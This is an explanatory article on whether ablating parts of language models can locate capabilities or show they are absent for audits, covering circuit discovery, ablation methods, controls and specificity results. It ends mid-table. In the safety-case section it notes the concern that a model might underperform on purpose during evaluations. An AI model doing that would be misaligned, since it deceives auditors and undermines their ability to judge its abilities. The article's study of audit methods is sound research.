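# Can ablating parts of a language model show where a capability lies? Specificity, shared components and what audits can conclude

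## What does it mean to locate a capability by ablation?

Ablation is a way of studying what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher switches off one or more parts, runs the network again and records which abilities suffer. In work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, the method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. If a model can no longer add numbers once certain parts are off, this may not show that those parts carry the ability to add, because the same parts may serve nearly everything else the model does.

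The question matters for audits because an auditor might like to report where in a model a dangerous skill sits, or that switching off some parts has removed it. Broadly, an audit is an assessment of what a model can do, by its developer or an outsider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for rigorous work by third parties, with deep access to non-public information, that checks a company's safety claims and practices as well as its systems. It would count an ablation experiment as an evaluation, its term for any activity that measures properties of a model. The broad sense suits ablation better, because whether damage is good evidence about ability doesn't depend on who runs the experiment. An outsider does need access to the model's internals, not just a chat window, and *Frontier AI Auditing* includes internals in what developers should open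 to auditors.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds of entries long in a small model and can run to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back for later layers to read. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself.

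A layer has two stages. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write them as two additions, which in words (and without some rescaling steps) come to:

stream after attention = stream + sum of the outputs of the attention heads

stream after the layer = stream after attention + output of the MLP block

An attention head moves information between token positions. Some of its weights determine which earlier positions it reads from, and others determine what it copies from them. The heads in a layer work in parallel, so none uses another's output. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each with one set of weights that determines how strongly it responds to the stream and another that determines what it adds to the stream. Elhage and colleagues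 left MLP blocks out of most of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

Because each part adds its output to a sum that all later parts can read, a part in layer 2 can affect a part in layer 20 directly, without going through the parts in between. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with parts as nodes and an edge from each part to every later part that can read its output. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Usually they divide it coarsely, into nodes called components, each of which is one attention head or one whole MLP block. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each,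 so it has 156 components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports between 234 and 1,188 components in the more recent models it studies, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. One MLP block therefore holds thousands of neurons, so switching off a single component can change a large part of the model's computation.

### One ablation on one prompt

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard exercise, the indirect object task. The model gets a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Choosing the name that appears only once solves the task. The task is convenient because the answer is a single token and researchers can change the names, places and objects while keeping the sentence pattern fixed.

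Wang and colleagues score the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of them. Other papers report lower accuracy for the same model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods which had the model generate its answer freely, reports 92%. Measured performance on the task therefore depends on who scores it and how, even before any ablation.

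Now we ablate one attention head, 9.9 in GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). The logits below are invented because Wang and colleagues report averages over many sentences.

1. Run the intact model on the sentence about Mary and John. Suppose "Mary" gets a logit of 17.0 and "John" 13.5. The difference is 3.5, which makes Mary about 33 times as probable as John.
2. Run the same sentence again. Layers 0 to 8 compute exactly what they computed before. In layer 9, discard the output of head 9.9 at the final position and add a substitute to the stream in its place, for example a vector of zeros or the head's average output over other sentences. Every later part then works from the altered stream.
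3. Read off the logits. Suppose they are now 15.8 and 13.7. The difference has shrunk to 2.1, and Mary is only about 8 times as probable as John.

Ablating the head lowered the logit difference by 1.4 on this sentence. Mary still had the higher logit, so an experimenter who recorded only which name scored higher would report no damage. Researchers repeat the procedure over many sentences and average the results, since a single sentence may be unusual.

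Head 9.9 is a sensible choice because Wang and colleagues identified it as one of three "name movers", heads that attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. They replaced a head's output with its average over sentences of the same pattern with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name belongs there but keeps the information that some name does. Replacing the output with zeros would have removed both. The effect of an ablation therefore depends on the replacement, and some replacements also disrupt the model in other ways.

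### From single parts to circuits

One head rarely does a task alone. A circuit is a small set of parts, and the connections between them, thought to be responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before, and others use this signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary". The team found the circuit by hand, working backwards from the output.

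For larger models, researchers mostly hand the search to an attribution method, a procedure that scores every part for its influence on the answer. The direct way is to pair each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer, copy one part's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and see how far the answer moves. This costs a separate run for every part. Cheaper methods estimate the same quantity for all parts at once:

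score of a part ≈ (its activation on the corrupted prompt − its activation on the clean prompt) × (sensitivity of the answer to that activation)

The highest-scoring parts become the circuit. Li and Subramani, for example, take the top 10% of parts for each of 1,000 prompts from a task and keep those that make the top 10% for at least half the prompts. This method uses scores from only that task, and a part that the model needs for everything can score highly on every task.

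How good is a circuit once found? One common test is sufficiency: the circuit alone, with the rest ablated, should still perform the task. Mueller and colleagues put this as a fraction,

faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

so that 1 means the circuit matches the model and 0 means it is no better than nothing. They compute it at many circuit sizes, and with reason, because the whole model is trivially sufficient for every task it can do. By a simpler ratio, Wang and colleagues found that their circuit kept 87% of the full logit difference. That number needs a caveat, however. They ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block running, and when they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer the model could not do the task. Their 26 heads suffice with the MLP blocks' help.

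Necessity goes the other way: remove the circuit and see what the task loses. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as zeroing a part and measuring the drop, but a bare drop proves little, since removing any large set of parts will cost something. The better question is whether removing the circuit costs more than removing a comparable set, a matched control. Li and Subramani draw theirs at random from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and define

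necessity = (accuracy after ablating the control − accuracy after ablating the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set a similar standard, under which knocking out the circuit must do more harm than knocking out at least 90% of random circuits. All four circuits they took from real transformers passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model, but one failed when they were drawn from the whole model and so could include parts of the circuit itself.

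Neither test asks whether the circuit belongs to its task in particular. That property is specificity: removing a task's circuit should harm that task more than removing the circuits of other tasks does. Li and Subramani measure it by the specificity gap,

specificity gap = accuracy the task loses when its own circuit is ablated − average accuracy it loses when other tasks' circuits are ablated

A circuit can pass the test of necessity and still have a gap close to zero. The table below uses invented figures for one model with two tasks, the names task above and addition. The circuits for the two tasks have the same size and make-up, so one random control serves for both.

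| Parts ablated (invented figures) | Accuracy on names | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| Random matched control | 80% | 72% |
| Names circuit | 20% | 15% |
| Addition circuit | 22% | 12% |

The names circuit is clearly necessary for the names task. Its necessity is (80 − 20) ÷ 90, or 0.67, and a researcher who ran only the first three rows of the names column would have a respectable result. But ablating the addition circuit harms performance on names almost as much. The specificity gap is 70 − 68, or 2 percentage points, for names and 68 − 65, or 3 points, for addition. If the model had kept 85% on names without its addition circuit, the gap for names would have been 65 points, and necessity would still have been 0.67.

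Figures like those in the table would arise if the two circuits shared most of their parts. Li and Subramani suggest a plausible example of such shared parts, MLP blocks that put tokens into a form the rest of the network can use. Every task needs these blocks, so the attribution method selects them for every task. The random control does not expose the problem because it is drawn from outside the circuit, where the remaining parts are less important. The researcher in this example has found parts that the model needs, but is wrong to call them the names circuit. The example is not far-fetched, since Li and Subramani measured gaps close to zero for circuits built from whole components.

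### Two conclusions an auditor may want

Ablation most directly suggests a localisation claim, namely that particular parts of the model carry the capability. The argument for this claim is roughly as follows.

- The test score measures the capability in question.
- Ablating the parts lowers the score by more than ablating a matched control does.
- The loss comes from the absence of what the parts contribute, and not from the substitute values upsetting the rest of the network.
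- The parts matter more to this capability than to others.
- Another sample of prompts, or another reasonable attribution method, would pick out much the same parts.

An auditor who has only compared the circuit with a random control has shown that the circuit is necessary for the task, but the word "locate" can suggest more than that. Mueller and colleagues use it to mean finding the parts that matter most for performing a task, a reasonable sense that involves no comparison with other tasks. Auditors usually want a stronger sense that includes this comparison, because they want to monitor or remove those parts and leave the rest of the model working.

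The other conclusion is that the model, or an edited version of it, lacks the capability (an absence claim). Such claims already appear as "inability arguments" in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rely on them. The usual evidence is behavioural. In *Safety Cases* (2024), a red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways in which the system could cause unacceptable outcomes, then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those plans should be able to do. The developers try to train the system to do these tasks and show that it still fails. The argument also assumes that such training reliably brings out what the system can do, and that the system will keep failing as it learns or changes in use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) adds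 the worry that a model might underperform on purpose.

The same paper grants that an inability argument could in theory rest instead on understanding of the system. It gives what it calls a trivial example, that one can conclude GPT-2 cannot process audio from its architecture and training data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanism inspection, alongside red-team testing, among the evidence for claims that a system is incapable of serious harm. Ablation would be relevant here, most obviously when a developer finds the parts behind a dangerous skill, permanently disables them and reports that the skill is gone. That report needs nearly all the support that the localisation claim needs, and more.

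- No other parts of the model can do the same work by another route.
- The edited model fails the test because it lacks the capability, and not because the ablation has left it unable to read the question or write an answer.
- No prompt, tool or further training would bring the capability back.

Claims that a model lacks a capability are harder to establish than claims about where a capability lies. A localisation claim compares amounts of damage, which an auditor can measure on a finite set of tasks. An absence claim covers every way of using or modifying the model, so one success refutes it. An auditor may also want to infer that an unedited model lacks a skill because no ablation found any parts for it, but that inference can be no stronger than the search for those parts.

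In the invented table, turning off the names circuit leaves the model at 20% on names and 15% on addition. The more likely explanation is that the ablation has broken the model generally. If so, the failure on names is poor evidence of where the skill was, and poor evidence that the rest of the model could not recover it. Someone who read only the names column might miss this and report that the skill had been removed.

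## Does an ablation measure what it is taken to measure?

A localisation claim depends on the model doing worse because it lost what the ablated part contributed. This can be false even when the drop is large and repeatable. The value that replaces the part can itself lower performance, and a small coding mistake can switch off something else. The score before ablation must also be high enough to fall, and the drop needs a fair comparison.

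### What to put in a part's place

Write A(x) for the output of a component on the prompt x. Ablation methods differ in the value they substitute for it.

| Method | Value that replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(X′)], the component's average output over prompts X′ from the task |
| Resample | A(X′), its output on one other prompt drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), its output on π(x), a version of x without the information the task needs |
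| Optimal | a\* = the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X; a), M(X))] |

Li and Janson proposed the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. M(X) is the intact model's prediction, M(X; a) is its prediction when the component always outputs a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. No formula gives a\* directly, so they start from the mean and adjust it step by step to reduce the loss.

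Suppose, to simplify, that a head outputs a single number, 4 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 6 when it is plural. Zero ablation replaces this output with 0. The later layers were trained only on outputs of 4 and 6, so they may not respond sensibly to a 0, which is not neutral and may act like an extreme case of "singular". Li and Subramani call zero arbitrary for this reason, and reran their main experiments with mean ablation. The mean here is 5, which is closer to the usual values but also never occurs in training. Resampling inserts a 4 or a 6, which both occur in training, but half the time the value is wrong for the sentence.

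Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from the substitute "spoofing". They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, two labels, and one component that it relies on entirely. If an ablation only deletes information, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the ablation instead inserts the component's output for the other input, it removes the same information, but the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

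Even if each coordinate of an activation has a value it normally takes, the combination may be one the model does not normally produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, with (r, 0) and (0, r) on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also measured such departures in three current intervention methods, but not in plain ablation of heads. They call a departure harmless if later computation ignores it, and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed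 that an intervention can succeed through a dormant pathway, but Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. An unfamiliar activation is therefore a reason to check a result further, but not enough to dismiss it.

Counterfactual ablation limits the problem by changing little, such as only the names in a sentence. But it requires a suitable partner for every prompt. Li and Janson point out that adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one place, so most of the substituted activations belong to a different word. The method also misses any part that does the same thing on both prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives the example of a coding task in which both prompts contain the same variable name, so swapping activations between them misses the parts that copy the name. The paper uses mean ablation instead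 and argues that the loss of rigour is tolerable.

One could train a model with dropout, which switches off random parts during training and so teaches the model, roughly, to treat zero as a sign that a part is missing. Li and Janson object that retraining changes the model under study, and that dropout encourages it to spread each computation over many parts, which makes abilities harder to locate.

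### How much of the damage comes from the substitute

Researchers can use optimal ablation to estimate the harm done by other substitutes. Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert a value that does not depend on the current prompt. Optimal ablation inserts the fixed value that does the least damage on a given task. It therefore does no more damage than the other methods, even when they insert a random value, because the expected damage from a random value is an average over fixed values. Optimal ablation also gives the model no more information about the prompt than they do, so Li and Janson attribute all of the other methods' extra damage to spoofing.

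They measured this for every component of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. "Damage" in the table is the KL divergence between the ablated and intact models' predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

| Method | Mean damage per component | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
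|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with a better constant than zero avoids almost nine-tenths of the damage that zero ablation does. The ranking of components also changes, which may matter more to an auditor because researchers build circuits from the top-ranked components. Counterfactual and optimal ablation give nearly the same result for the median component, but mean damage is about eight times higher under counterfactual ablation, so the two methods must give very different results for a minority of components.

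Optimal ablation measures how well a model could do without a part, given the most helpful constant in its place. This can differ from how much the intact model relies on that part, so these results do not make optimal ablation the correct measure of importance. Li and Janson also concede that it can bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, and that some spoofing may remain because no constant is neutral for every component. Optimal ablation is still a demanding test of necessity, because a large loss under the best constant cannot be due to a poor choice of constant, assuming the search for the best one succeeded.

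The choice of ablation method can also decide whether a circuit looks close to the best for its size or far from it. Li and Janson compared the indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand with circuits found by automated search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage than the manual one. Under the other methods they tried, circuits with fewer connections than the manual one did 84–85% less damage.

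Mueller and colleagues found no such advantage for optimal ablation when they used it to search for circuits. On the same task and model, circuits found with optimal and mean ablation scored 0.30 and 0.29, on a measure where 0 is perfect and random circuits score 0.75. Those found with counterfactual ablation scored 0.03. However, Mueller and colleagues scored every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found the same way. They also fitted the constants separately from the search to save computation. Li and Janson's comparison has a similar bias, because they used optimal ablation to score the circuits they had found with it.

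Recent work suggests that the choice of ablation method sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes not at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from different bands of inputs to one task. Under resample ablation, circuit parts found on one band helped slightly more on that band than elsewhere. This difference was statistically significant in every model, but under mean ablation it was significant in none. It also vanished under zero ablation, but the larger models' accuracy had then fallen to 2% or less, which left little room for a difference to appear. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found zero ablation harsher than mean ablation and its results more variable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the heads in GPT-2 small that serve as backups for others. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753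 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the ablation method and six other choices across thousands of analyses of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size. But fixing the ablation method reduced disagreement between the conclusions an auditor would file by only 3 percentage points, so a standard that prescribed one method would do little to reduce it.

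Different ablation methods agree in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies models that see sums with answers one too high and continue the pattern. Ablating the selected heads reduced accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised accuracy on the ordinary answers to 100%, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zero, an average or a value specific to the prompt. A generally disrupted model would not start getting ordinary sums right, so spoofing is an unlikely explanation. The pattern of errors after an ablation can be better evidence than the size of the drop in accuracy.

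### Switching off something else

All of this assumes that the code ablates the intended part. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that an existing program for zeroing attention heads did not, because of a mistake that is easy to make.

In GPT-2, the heads of a layer do not write to the residual stream separately. The attention block first lays their outputs end to end in one long vector and multiplies this by a matrix, the output projection, which turns it into the block's contribution to the stream. Take a block with two heads that output one number each, 3 and 1, and a stream that is two numbers wide:

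(3, 1) × [2, 1; 1, −1] = (3×2 + 1×1, 3×1 + 1×(−1)) = (7, 2)

The semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. The first row determines what head 1 adds to the stream, and the second determines what head 2 adds.

| | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 adds | 6 | 3 |
| Head 2 adds | 1 | −1 |
| Output of the intact block | 7 | 2 |
| Output with head 1 zeroed before the projection | 1 | −1 |
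| Output with the first slice zeroed after the projection | 0 | 2 |

Removing head 1 requires setting the 3 to zero before the multiplication, which leaves exactly what head 2 adds. The faulty code instead zeroed the first slice of the block's output, which already held contributions from both heads. This deleted what head 2 had added to the first channel and kept what head 1 had added to the second. The code would have been correct only if each head wrote solely to its own slice of the stream, which the output projection does not ensure.

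Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using a copying task in which the model is given four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should produce the fourth. The measured damage from ablating each head under the faulty version was almost uncorrelated with the damage under the correct one (r = 0.057, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. On average the versions differed by 0.067 nats per head (a nat is a unit of log-probability using natural logarithms), more than twice the average effect of ablating a randomly chosen head in the correct version. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the two lists again had no head in common.

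Huang audited only one program, so the number of published results that contain this mistake is unknown. The mistake can't be detected from the output, because the faulty version also ranks some heads above the rest. Huang's remedy is to run automatic tests before the experiment. They check that the intervention zeroes the intended slice before the projection, leaves every other channel unchanged, and has no lasting effect once it is removed.

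### Scores with no room to move

With the corrected code, Huang examined how to score the damage. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but none of the 200 sums of two numbers between 1 and 20 that Huang used as a comparison task.

If the model scores 0.0% on the comparison task, no ablation can lower that score, so any heads whose ablation harms copying at all will look specific to copying. This floor effect makes claims of specificity especially unreliable. The problem is milder near the ceiling. Accuracy can still fall from 99.5%, but, as in the example of Mary and John, only once the right word is no longer the model's top prediction.

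Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, or typical probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%. Ablating one of the five heads Huang eventually selected lowered the log-probability on copying by an average of 0.41 nats, roughly a fall from 44% to 29%, which might not change accuracy.

Log-probability can also fall on arithmetic even when the model gets no sums right, but it is less clear what a decrease would mean. Such a model has little arithmetic ability to lose, and an ablation might lower the probability of the right answer just by making the model less likely to answer with a number. A better comparison task would be one the model can do, with a score well away from both 0% and 100%.

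### Compared with what?

If a researcher picks the five heads with the largest effects out of 144, their effects will look impressive even if all the differences between heads are noise. Huang guarded against this by splitting the 200 copying examples in half, using one half (the discovery set) only to select the heads and the other (the held-out set) only to evaluate them. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the heads were not selected because of a lucky sample of prompts. The selected heads were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11.

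To test whether ablating other heads would have done as much harm, which held-out data cannot show, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model. Huang drew another 1,000 sets that excluded the selected heads but matched their number in each layer. Layer matching matters because ablating a head in layer 0 can disturb everything that follows, whatever that head computes. However, only nine unselected heads were available in layer 0.

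| Set of five heads, held-out copying examples | Mean damage (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

None of the random or layer-matched sets did as much damage as the selected heads, which gives a p-value of 0.001 in each comparison, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws. The p-values for DistilGPT2 were the same. Heads chosen on one set of prompts therefore have a much larger effect on another set than ordinary heads do. But Huang computed every figure by averaging the effects of ablating heads one at a time, so the experiment does not show what happens when all five are ablated together.

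Ablating random heads also partly controls for spoofing. Their outputs are set to zero too, so any harm common to all zeroed heads would show up in their results. But zeroing a head with a large output changes the residual stream more than zeroing one with a small output, and the selected heads may be those with large outputs. Huang notes that zeros are unfamiliar to the model but did not repeat the experiment with another substitute.

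*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a control on image classifiers to check whether an ablation does damage because it removes what a block computed or because any change of that size would. Replacing a block's output with its mean changes the residual stream by some vector, say (3, −1, 0). The control makes a change of the same size at the same place but shuffles the entries, for example to (−1, 0, 3), so the change no longer matches what the block computed. If the shuffled change does as much damage as the real one, the ablation has mostly measured how fragile the network is at that point.

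This is nearly what happened in MambaVision-T, a network that combines attention with another kind of block. Averaged over blocks, real ablation lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points, and the difference between real and shuffled damage lay between −0.044 and +0.016 points. The test can detect a difference, since in DeiT-Small, an ordinary image transformer, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. The comparison is slightly uneven, because removing a single MambaVision block does so little damage that there is little for the block's content to explain. Removing all of MambaVision's blocks of one type at once did much more damage than the shuffled equivalent. The method isn't specific to images, and Huang's five heads would be a natural place to try it.

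Random baselines are just as useful for tests of sufficiency. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identified a circuit of six heads in a transformer that classifies particle jets. With the other heads off, the circuit scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight of them matched or beat the circuit. The size of the random sets also matters. Mahale found that random circuits appeared to give more consistent conclusions than discovered ones, because very large random circuits touch every component and so all lead to the same conclusion. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones gave more consistent conclusions.

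These controls establish that the selected heads matter for copying, but not whether their role is specific to copying. To test this, Huang subtracted the damage that ablating the heads did to arithmetic from the damage it did to copying. This measure has the same purpose as the specificity gap, but it compares tasks rather than circuits.

| | Damage to copying minus damage to arithmetic (nats) | p-value against random heads |
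|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200 examples per task | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 examples per task | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 examples per task | 0.492 | 0.001 |

In the first run, about 77 of 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large as that of the selected heads. If ablating the selected heads worsened copying by 0.412 nats and the difference was 0.139, it worsened arithmetic by 0.273 nats, about two-thirds as much. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run and to reporting it whatever the outcome. In that run, ablating the selected heads again harmed copying more than either control did, but the evidence of specificity was weaker, because about 273 of 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large.

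A p-value of 0.274 does not show that the heads are unspecific. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) notes of its own controls that failing to reject a null hypothesis is not a test of equivalence. To argue that there is no difference, researchers have to state beforehand how small a difference would count as none and show that all the plausible values are below it. Kousar and Zia did this with a margin of 0.10 percentage points, but Huang set no margin. Although a less careful researcher might have reported the first run on GPT-2 small as promising, the result is best read as a failure to establish specificity.

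DistilGPT2 passed the same test easily. Ablating its selected heads worsened copying by 0.586 nats and arithmetic by only about 0.09, so the procedure can find heads that matter much more to one task than to another. But DistilGPT2 got every sum wrong, so this result too depends on a comparison with a task the model cannot do.

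## Does ablating a task's circuit harm that task more than others?

Huang's test of specificity was weak because neither GPT-2 model could do the comparison task, arithmetic. Li and Subramani avoid most of this problem by finding circuits for six tasks, ablating each circuit in turn and measuring the damage to all six tasks. They found that when circuits are made up of whole components, ablating a task's own circuit harms that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit does. They published the study in May 2026 and revised it up to October, changing some of the figures but not this main finding.

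Two of the tasks, adding numbers and evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", involve applying rules. Two others, the indirect object task and CopyColors, need only information in the prompt. CopyColors consists of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt. The last two, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, are sets of multiple-choice science exam questions. The five models, which have between 2 and 4 billion parameters, are Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, versions of those two that their developers trained further to follow instructions, and Qwen3-4B. For each task, the study uses 1,000 prompts to find the circuit and 200 others to measure the damage.

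### How the two attribution methods work

Both attribution methods need a corrupted version of each prompt. This version swaps the two names in the indirect object task, flips one "true" or "false" in the Boolean task, and reorders the options in the multiple-choice tasks so that a different letter is correct.

The simplest of the low-compute methods, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient, the rate at which the answer's score changes as that output changes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that because EAP takes the gradient only at the clean prompt, it underestimates a component's effect wherever the score is locally flat. Suppose the logit difference rises one for one with a head's output until the output reaches 3, and then stays level. The head outputs 5 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Copying the corrupted output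 into the clean run would lower the logit difference from 3 to 1, an effect of −2. But the gradient at 5 is zero, so EAP estimates the effect as (1 − 5) × 0 = 0.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) proposed fixing this with EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the example, the gradients at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so the score is −4 × 0.5 = −2, which is correct. The procedure for a whole model is as follows.

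1. Run the clean and the corrupted prompt and record what every component outputs on each.
2. Mix the vectors that represent the two prompts' tokens in several proportions, and run the model on each mixture.
3. For each mixture, compute the gradient of the answer's score with respect to every component's output, and average these gradients.
4. Multiply the change in each component's output, from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, by its average gradient.

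Mueller and colleagues also describe a variant that mixes activations instead of inputs, which requires a separate interpolation for each layer. The mixtures are not real text, so EAP-IG also relies on how the model behaves in states it doesn't normally enter. Li and Subramani found that the averaging made little difference, with EAP and EAP-IG ranking the components almost identically (mean rank correlation 0.977), and they report only EAP-IG.

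The other method is relevance patching, or RelP (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the change in output but replaces the gradient with a "propagation coefficient". RelP computes this coefficient by working backwards from the answer's score, dividing the credit for each layer's output among that layer's inputs. The rules for dividing credit are meant to keep the total the same from layer to layer.

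- In an attention head, treat the attention weights as fixed, so that credit flows only through what the head copies.
- Where the model rescales a vector, treat the scaling factor as fixed.
- Where a neuron multiplies its input by a factor that itself depends on the input, treat that factor as fixed.
- Where the model multiplies two signals together, give half the credit to each.

RelP's rule for neurons can predict the effect of patching much better than the gradient does. GELU, a common formula for a neuron's response, multiplies the input x by Φ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. At x = −0.75, Φ(x) is 0.227, the output is −0.170, and the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of 0.0008. If patching changes the input to 0, the output rises by 0.170. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.0008 = 0.0006, and RelP predicts 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.170. RelP is exactly right here only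 because the new input is 0. If the new input were 1, the output would rise by 1.01 and RelP would predict 0.40, which is poor but still much better than the gradient's 0.001.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared gradient and RelP estimates with actual patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for the gradient estimates and 0.956 for RelP's. They used the plain gradient method, without averaging over mixtures, so the test does not show that RelP ranks components better than EAP-IG.

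### From scores to three measures

Li and Subramani vary how many components each prompt's circuit contains and how often a component must recur to enter the task's circuit, but most of their results use the top 10% and half the prompts. They measure consistency by

reuse = average over prompts of (components of that prompt's circuit that are also in the task's circuit ÷ components in that prompt's circuit)

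For example, four prompts might have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, e} and {a, c, f}. The task's circuit is then {a, b, c}, because each of those components appears in at least two of the four. This circuit includes all of the first prompt's circuit and two-thirds of each of the others, so reuse is 0.75.

Accuracy here is the share of test prompts on which the model's most probable next token is the right answer. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is ablated than when the matched control is ablated, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is a task's loss when its own circuit is ablated minus its average loss when each of the other five tasks' circuits is ablated. If addition loses 80 points without its own circuit and 70, 60, 80, 50 and 40 points without the others, the average of the others is 60 and the gap is 20 points.

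### Consistent circuits with almost no gap

Component circuits are consistent, with median reuse across models and tasks of 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. The figures in an earlier version of the study were 90.7% and 61.1%, so the RelP figure is less settled.

High reuse is not evidence that a model has the skill, however. Li and Subramani also measured reuse in OLMo-2-1B, whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. Under a stricter rule that required a component to recur in 95% of prompts, reuse was highest early in training, at 44–67% during the first 32 billion tokens. The model stayed near chance on four of the six tasks for most of its main training run. The study's first version also lists a copy that had not yet been trained on any text, and its reuse was 46–54% when each prompt's circuit took the top 5% of components. An auditor could therefore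 find a stable "circuit" for something the model can't do.

The table gives necessity and the specificity gap for each model, averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | Necessity, EAP-IG | Necessity, RelP | Gap in points, EAP-IG (zero / mean ablation) | Gap in points, RelP (zero / mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.4 / 1.4 | 13.1 / 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.63 | 0.08 | 1.1 / 1.7 | 13.7 / 12.8 |
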